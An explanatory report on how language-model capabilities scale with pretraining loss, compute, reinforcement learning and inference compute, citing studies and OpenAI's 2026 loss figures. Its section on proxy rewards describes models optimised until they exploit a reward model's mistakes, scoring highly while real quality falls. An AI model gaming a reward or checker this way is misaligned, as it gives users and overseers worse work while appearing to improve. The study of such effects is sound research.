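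The choice of held-out text also affected how the models compared, even though the models and their task scores stayed the same. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on a collection of 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which group looked better. A likely reason is that training on code lowered the RedPajama models' loss on code without making them much better at reading.

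Small differences in how a team runs a test can have a similar effect. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with a second project's on ten shared tasks and found different patterns on three. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in the second project but rose and then fell in Gadre's results, where the test offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ scores showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in the second project, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses.

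The BoolQ example suggests that the 39% figure may be too pessimistic for forecasts of leading models. Small models often score near chance on hard tasks, and a trend may appear only once the models cover a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement might solve some of these problems. But forecasters can't assume that a particular task will follow a regular trend.

### Predicting hard tasks from easier ones

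Scores on individual tasks are erratic, but models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to build scaling laws without training any models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%.

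Ruan and colleagues treat these three numbers as a model's capability and propose two relations:

capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

score on a new task = σ(β × capability + α)

The first relation is the same kind of line that Ho and colleagues fitted, and its constants, θ and ν, differ between model families. But the second relation's constants, α and β, which describe the new task, are the same for every family. If this is right, a better training recipe changes only the first relation, and a forecaster can keep using the second.

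To test this, they fitted the second relation on 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. In a separate test on tasks where a model must act over many steps, they predicted GPT-4's scores closely from those of much weaker models. They also published their formulas in May 2024, before they could know how later models would score. In September, they found that the formulas worked well for 20 new models.

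The second relation predicts one kind of test score from others, so it needs a model that someone has already trained and tested. It can't be used to predict how capable a model next year's recipe will produce with a given compute budget. Ruan and colleagues did predict gains from two techniques that they describe as post-training, but these were prompting a model to reason step by step and combining several answers. They didn't test the kind of RL behind reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of those models in the month of their final check. A recipe that improved mathematics far more than general knowledge could still fit their scheme if the three capability numbers captured the difference.

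### The best score for a given compute budget

A more direct approach is to measure how well finished models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 models with existing results and over 2,000 that they tested themselves. Most of the existing results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many of these models share a base model and differ only in post-training, so comparing them shows how much post-training can change a model's score.

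Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve for the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fit penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so only about 2% of models lie above the curve.

They avoided the single best score because it depends on luck and on how many people tried. One fine-tuned version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.48 on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best version scored 0.08.

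The next table gives their estimates for 10^24 operations of pretraining compute, a little under twice what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The last column describes how well the curve they fitted to one period predicted the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.83 | Some early drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 0.70 | Stable |
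| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | Rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 0.54 | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 0.56 | Stable |

The first period covered everything up to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters that followed, ending in March 2025. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

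That is less precise than it sounds, because the share could be anywhere from 96% to 100%, so new models could beat the old curve twice as often as expected and still pass. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Each test also looked only one period ahead, and only at levels of compute that both periods covered.

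The newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study are a more demanding test because they were released between April 2024 and March 2026, when reasoning models spread widely. The curves from the leaderboard were still above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the attainable score rose mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

Post-training matters most for mathematics and following instructions. Base models score close to the curve for finished models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Knowledge seems to come largely from pretraining, while a base model's skill in mathematics may stay mostly hidden until a developer trains the model to use it.

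In a separate analysis by parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Post-training can't explain the whole rise, because developers also trained small models on far more text over time. Even so, training a model of this size on 13 trillion tokens takes only about 10^24 operations, so the table's 0.54 for mathematics is probably well below what that much compute could achieve by 2026.

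Among leading models, whether scores rise with pretraining compute again depends on the task. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, did not. A forecaster could therefore still use pretraining compute to predict a model's knowledge, but would need to update forecasts of its mathematical ability as post-training improves.

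### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In some cases, a base model with a lower loss becomes a worse finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of the open model OLMo-1B, released from different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned them on the same examples of helpful conversation. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

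Because all the copies came from one training run, they also differed in how far the learning rate had fallen. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained their own small networks, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and ran the full learning-rate schedule for each amount of text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more text a network had been trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first, extra text improved the networks faster than it made them sensitive to noise, but beyond some point the sensitivity grew faster, and the loss after adding noise began to rise.

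Fine-tuning did the same kind of damage. Larger parameter changes made the turning point come earlier, while smaller ones did less damage but also limited what the network could learn from fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much this affects large models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,500 when the smaller model began to get worse. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, so some widely used models may be near that point if the ratio is what matters, which nobody has shown. Springer and colleagues also left RL for later work. A decline of 2 or 3% is small next to the gains from post-training in mathematics. Over-training can reverse the link between loss and ability within one family of small models, but it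 probably explains little of the change in leading models.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Leading developers usually keep their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses for its models from GPT-3.5 onward in "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft then published the loss for its MAI-2 base model on the same held-out data. The third column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

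| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | (not in his post) |
| Recent OpenAI models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" mathematical results |
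| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities, not specified |

These losses aren't comparable to Chinchilla's much higher loss of about 2, because OpenAI measured them on held-out code from inside the company, and code is usually easier to predict than ordinary text.

The post charted the losses over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees little difference in the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He also finds GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 similar, and sees a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. He attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

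Other details also suggest that much of the fall in loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to the mathematics model's 0.76 came late. A footnote in OpenAI's post mentions a steep acceleration in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that MAI-2's loss of 0.819 was close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026.

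Measured ability rose in the meantime. METR's estimate that the time horizon doubled about every seven months implies roughly a 25-fold increase between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, 100% on the 2025 AIME and 40.3% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A forecaster in 2023 who had known what OpenAI's losses would be until late 2025, and had trusted the existing link between loss and ability, would have predicted almost no progress.

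### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki nevertheless argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI. In his simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to bring out the model's latent abilities. He says GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning step by step, which encouraged OpenAI to train this ability deliberately and led to reasoning models.

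On this account, developers spent the years of flat loss catching up with what GPT-4's pretraining had made possible. Pachocki also points out that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and we would learn little from running GPT-2 and GPT-3 on today's tests. By contrast, a developer can measure loss the same way for many years.

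Pachocki's most vivid evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities of this importance to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits to development based partly on loss.

The argument's weakness is that latent ability is hard to measure separately from the post-training that brings it out. If a model with an old base does something new, Pachocki can say the ability was there all along, and if it doesn't, he can say nobody has found the right training yet. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support him, because the best scores of finished models rose more steadily with pretraining compute than the scores of base models did. But the best mathematics scores at a given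 compute budget kept changing, so a forecaster could not have predicted them from pretraining alone.

The mathematics example has a similar problem. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the improvement, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time. A fair test would give the old and new base models the same post-training and inference compute, then compare their results on the mathematics problems.

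Even if loss did cause the jump, its size was hard to foresee. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss may be useful for ranking base models but not for predicting what the next one will be able to do. His forecast for the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to check because he doesn't name any abilities.

### The limits of the measure

Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss has four limits as a measure. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining, and he gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Developers use different training and test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on the data.

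The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how large a step is. The table below applies the power law from pretraining research to two invented floors, using the exponent 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. "Effective compute" means compute after allowing for better recipes. The right exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different, so only the contrast between the rows matters.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
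|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 0.6 | 41 times as much | 14 times as much |

If the lower loss floor is correct, the next step appears to need little extra compute and could come soon, but if the higher one is correct, it would take an enormous increase in compute or a series of better training recipes. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches the floor. Raw loss would then flatten even if ability kept rising at the same pace.

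The tokeniser is another difficulty. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the switch from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokeniser to the GPT-4o one, which has about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict.

Suppose GPT-4's tokeniser divides a file into 1,000 tokens, and the model has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If a new tokeniser divides the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 0.96. The difference of 0.05 is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without a correction, such a change in tokeniser would make the later models look worse than they were, and could hide some progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers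 again.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of held-out data. A small sample needn't distort the comparison much if every model is tested on the same text, because a passage that is unusually hard for one model will often be hard for the others.

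The kind of text may matter more. A company's recent code may use software libraries that didn't exist when its older models were trained, and some of it may have been written by AI models similar to the newer ones. Either would exaggerate the progress of recent models. Pachocki himself says code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The reversals that Lourie and colleagues found also came from switching between web text and code. OpenAI could address much of this problem by publishing the same chart for several kinds of text.

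Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suleyman supports publishing the score, but suggests that developers report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text rather than the number of tokens. That would remove most of the tokeniser's effect, though developers would still need to agree on which text to use.

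Microsoft's figure avoids both problems because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokeniser and Microsoft has access to OpenAI's held-out data. MAI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also useful to compare because their base models have nearly the same loss, but different companies post-trained them. If the finished models have similar abilities, that would support Pachocki's view that pretraining largely determines what a model can do. A large difference would point to post-training, or to something about the base models that their loss on OpenAI's code doesn't capture.

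## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have scaling laws of their own?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both follow regular curves, but researchers have tested these curves over much narrower ranges than the pretraining laws. As a developer uses more compute for reinforcement learning, a model's score on problems like those it trained on rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. When a finished reasoning model uses more compute on each answer, its score rises roughly with the logarithm of that compute. The constants in these curves depend heavily on the base model, the training recipe and the tasks.

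### From predicting text to earning reward

During pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token because the text supplies the right answer to each prediction. In the RL used to train reasoning models, the model writes a whole solution, often thousands of tokens long, and an automatic checker usually grades only the final result.

A law fitted to pretraining loss doesn't predict how well RL will work, because RL can raise a model's scores without lowering that loss. The training data also change during RL because the model learns from its own attempts, whereas a pretraining corpus stays the same. How much the model can learn from a problem depends on how well it already does on it. The usual methods work by comparing attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all of its, say, 16 attempts succeed or all of them fail.

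### A curve for RL

The largest public study of RL scaling used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did most of this work at Meta with an eight-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems that software can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and they recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. The results followed this curve:

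R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve, so a high B means most of the gain comes within a narrow range of compute.

The next table lists the fitted constants for four runs. The batch is the set of attempts used for each model update. Llama 4 Scout is a larger Meta model with a mixture-of-experts design.

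| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid, GPU-hours) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch of 768, answers of up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout as the starting model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Suppose that the first two runs both start with a pass rate of 0.30, which is an assumed figure. For the larger batch at 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is 0.075. The model has therefore made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain of 0.345, and its pass rate is 0.621. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

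| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.544 | 0.372 |
| 25,000 | 0.606 | 0.577 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.621 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

A developer who compared the two settings after 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Fitting the curve to the early part of each run can prevent this mistake, if that part is long enough to estimate the ceiling reliably.

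Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, then continued training to 100,000. The later pass rates were close to the curve's prediction. They also successfully predicted a run with Scout up to 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000.

These tests are easier than they sound because the predictions mostly covered the flat end of each curve. According to the fitted constants, the large run had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and Scout had made about 90% by 16,000. The predictions still weren't trivial, since a power law fitted to the large run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

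Shorter runs give much less information about the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), most runs ended well before scores levelled off. The team couldn't reliably estimate a ceiling from them, so it fitted a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute instead. The middle of an S-curve looks almost the same as a straight line, but the two give very different forecasts for a hundred times the compute.

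### Which choices raise the ceiling

The first table shows that a larger batch and longer answers each raise the ceiling by 0.035, more than the margin of error of about 0.02, and slow early training. A stronger starting model raises the ceiling by far more. Scout, the larger model, surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

Some technical details also had large effects on the ceiling. In many RL systems, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for each token. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with more precise numbers, the ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a popular formula for deciding how strongly to reinforce each token, with either of two newer formulas also raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such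 as how to average the error over answers of different lengths and how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

The study isn't fully consistent about whether two other choices shift the ceiling or mainly affect efficiency. Its summary lists the order of training problems among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in the detailed results the ceiling rose when the team stopped repeating problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The summary also lists how closely the generating program keeps up with the updates as mainly an efficiency choice, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the ceiling.

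The likely explanation is that the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. The team combined its best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid each one separately in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings barely moved, even without the extra precision that had added nine points earlier. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar in pretraining, where improvements helped less in combination than their separate effects suggested. A forecaster therefore can't add up the published gains from individual RL techniques to predict what a new recipe will achieve.

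The curve also describes only recipes that stay stable during training. One based on DeepSeek's published method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers reached the length limit. Khatri and colleagues were looking for a recipe that scales predictably, so the smooth curves for ScaleRL partly reflect how they chose it, and other recipes may not follow a curve that can be usefully extrapolated.

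### Longer reasoning at answer time

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, the school mathematics competition. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against the compute used for each answer. On both, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the points lay close to a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Ord calculates the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 preprint. On the inference chart, using a hundred times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, so b is around 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. He found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. For other combinations of model and test, the line is flatter or the score stops improving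 before 80%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so each line is presumably the middle of another S-curve.

A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference compute with every answer. Suppose a model answers at the 20% level for one cent. At this slope, an answer at the 80% level costs a dollar, so a million answers cost $1 million instead of $10,000. Adding customers spreads the cost of training but doesn't reduce the inference cost of each answer.

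Longer reasoning accounts for much of the early success of reasoning models. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the non-reasoning model it probably came from. At equal answer length, RL improved the score somewhat, but most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the older model couldn't do effectively. He roughly estimates that RL added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, while reaching their best scores took about 30 times as much compute per answer.

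If testers allow more compute per answer each year, the best published scores will rise even if the models stay the same. This makes it harder to interpret the faster progress that began in 2024, when these methods arrived.

### Has the cheap phase of RL ended?

The slope on o1's RL chart was about half as steep as the slope for inference compute. A hundred times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. Ord checks this against a later OpenAI chart, on which o1 and then o3 went from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. He also notes that o3, with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, matched o1's scores using roughly a third of the tokens.

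RL has still been a good use of compute because developers initially did so little of it. The table below shows total training compute when pretraining uses one unit and RL compute increases tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

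The first tenfold increases in RL compute add almost nothing to the total cost of training, but later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord estimates that by November 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

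He expects cheap RL to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5. After that, he thinks most progress within this approach will have to come from longer, more expensive answers. He also estimates that RL alone would need a million times more compute to match the gain between successive GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last.

Ord's point about costs is hard to dispute, since it holds for any input that starts small and grows quickly. His exchange rates are much less certain. The rate for RL comes mainly from a single company's results on a single mathematics competition. He compares RL with pretraining by multiplying that rate by a second one, between pretraining and inference, which comes partly from research on board games.

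One objection is that such exchange rates depend on how hard the task is. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of roughly ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. On the longer tasks, no practical amount of inference compute would let the older model match the newer one. An exchange rate measured on problems that both models can partly solve would not show this limit.

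RL's efficiency also isn't fixed. Ord's slope describes what OpenAI's recipes achieved with its models of 2024 and 2025. Khatri and colleagues found large differences between recipes applied to the same model, and an even larger gain from a better starting model. But for a fixed model and set of problems, their results are more pessimistic than Ord's, because their curve implies that RL eventually stops helping, while his straight line implies that it keeps helping but needs more compute for each further gain.

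Public evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. That fits steadily diminishing returns without a sudden stop. Leading developers keep the amount of RL compute secret, so outsiders can't work out how much it contributed to recent progress. Ord also wrote that growth in pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen steeply since then. If better base models make RL more productive, progress could continue well beyond his forecast even if he was right about scaling up RL alone.

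### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

To find out how much the base model matters, Shen and colleagues built a small version of the whole training process using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning, written as possible continuations of a game, and applied RL on puzzles with a known best line of play. Because the models were cheap to train, the team could vary pretraining and RL together across 36 combinations. The results fitted this law:

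R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves after RL with compute C, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score at C_ref, which is higher when pretraining loss is lower. The second term is the further gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which is larger for models pretrained on more text.

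The models' ranking by pretraining loss almost perfectly matched their ranking after RL, and the match became closer with more RL. Every base model went through the same post-training, which makes this a comparison that OpenAI's loss figures don't provide. The result supports the view that loss predicts what a finished model can do, as long as the post-training recipe stays fixed.

The law can also be used to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. Starting RL early from a weak base model was a poor use of compute. The best share for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. The best amount of pretraining text for a given pretraining budget stayed close to what Chinchilla's ratio predicts. In this setting, developers do better to increase pretraining and RL together, because increasing only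 RL would bring the poor returns that worry Ord.

Chess has exact rules and only 81 possible tokens in this set-up, so a result there could easily not hold for language. Shen and colleagues made a first check with a one-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 copies of the model, saved at different points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and applied the same fine-tuning and RL to each. Copies with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. Even the last copy had seen only 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than Springer and colleagues' small model had seen when extra pretraining began to worsen its results after fine-tuning. Nobody has published a similar test with a model close to the leading ones.

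### When the reward is only a proxy

A checker can compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. For summaries or advice, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The main model can then learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people wouldn't like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

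Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers, and optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

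They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the distribution of its answers moves away from the original. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Best-of-n involves no training. The model generates n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both formulas, α is the initial gain from optimisation, and β measures how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β).

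With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 when choosing among 1,000 answers and to 0.66 when choosing among 60,000. Anyone who watched only the proxy would see the answers apparently improving throughout.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More preference data also helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. A larger language model didn't over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one. Penalising the model during RL for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

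Gao's RL formula held through at least one change of method. Direct alignment methods train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of rise and decline with these methods, this time with GPT-4 judging the answers. Gao's formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

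Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of preference data that Gao's team had left open. They modelled answers as having random quality, drawn from a bell curve, and proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. If K is large, collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. If K is small, extra comparisons don't help at all. The developer should therefore let K grow with log M, because a model that moves further than its data can support risks over-optimising.

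They then ran experiments like Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in Gao's experiments, though, a network made the judgements instead of people, so the work hasn't shown that human judgements follow the same law.

Automatic checkers leave less room for this kind of failure, and they are one reason developers have concentrated RL on tasks that software can mark. They don't eliminate it, because a program can pass every test and still be badly written. The curve from Khatri and colleagues describes the reward the checker gives. If the checker is imperfect, the curve could rise while the quality users care about declines.

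### Whether the curves carry over

Changing the base model can change how RL in one subject affects performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks, including some in coding and planning, one improved while the other got worse. An RL curve fitted to one model's mathematics scores is therefore little help in predicting another model's general ability.

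They also tested how well the curves extrapolate, using two runs that started from the Qwen model. One trained only on mathematics, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a straight line in log compute and a sigmoid to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so those steps gave little basis for choosing between them for either run. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

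Cheng and colleagues predicted performance well for mathematics and for the average of all the benchmarks, but much less reliably for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had got clean curves for both mathematics and code when they trained on the two together. These findings are compatible because Khatri and colleagues tested on held-out problems from the training collections, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks. The form of an RL law seems to hold best for problems like those in training.

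The measured gain from RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL often raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved in one attempt but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, both shares rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Shen and colleagues found a milder version of the mathematics result in chess, where RL improved the first attempt much more than the best of 16. Part of the gain from RL is therefore greater reliability on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. A forecaster who adds the published gains from RL to those from repeated attempts would count some of the improvement twice.

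Results are harder still to extrapolate when rewards aren't simply right or wrong. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, which award points along the way. The average number of points did not extrapolate well, because a game's designers choose what earns points, and the totals needn't rise steadily as a player improves. The team then compared agents by which scored higher on each copy of the game, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

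The agents' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about four games in five. The line predicted results for runs with up to a hundred times more compute than those used to fit it. This trend was not visible in the game's own score.

Craftax did not scale smoothly throughout, however. The best network size usually grew with the compute budget but shrank over one part of the range, which the overall trend line hid. Zheng and colleagues connect the reversal to a known problem in RL, in which progress on one skill can delay the learning of others because the agent produces its own training data. They therefore argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

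## How can a change in a trend be told from noise?

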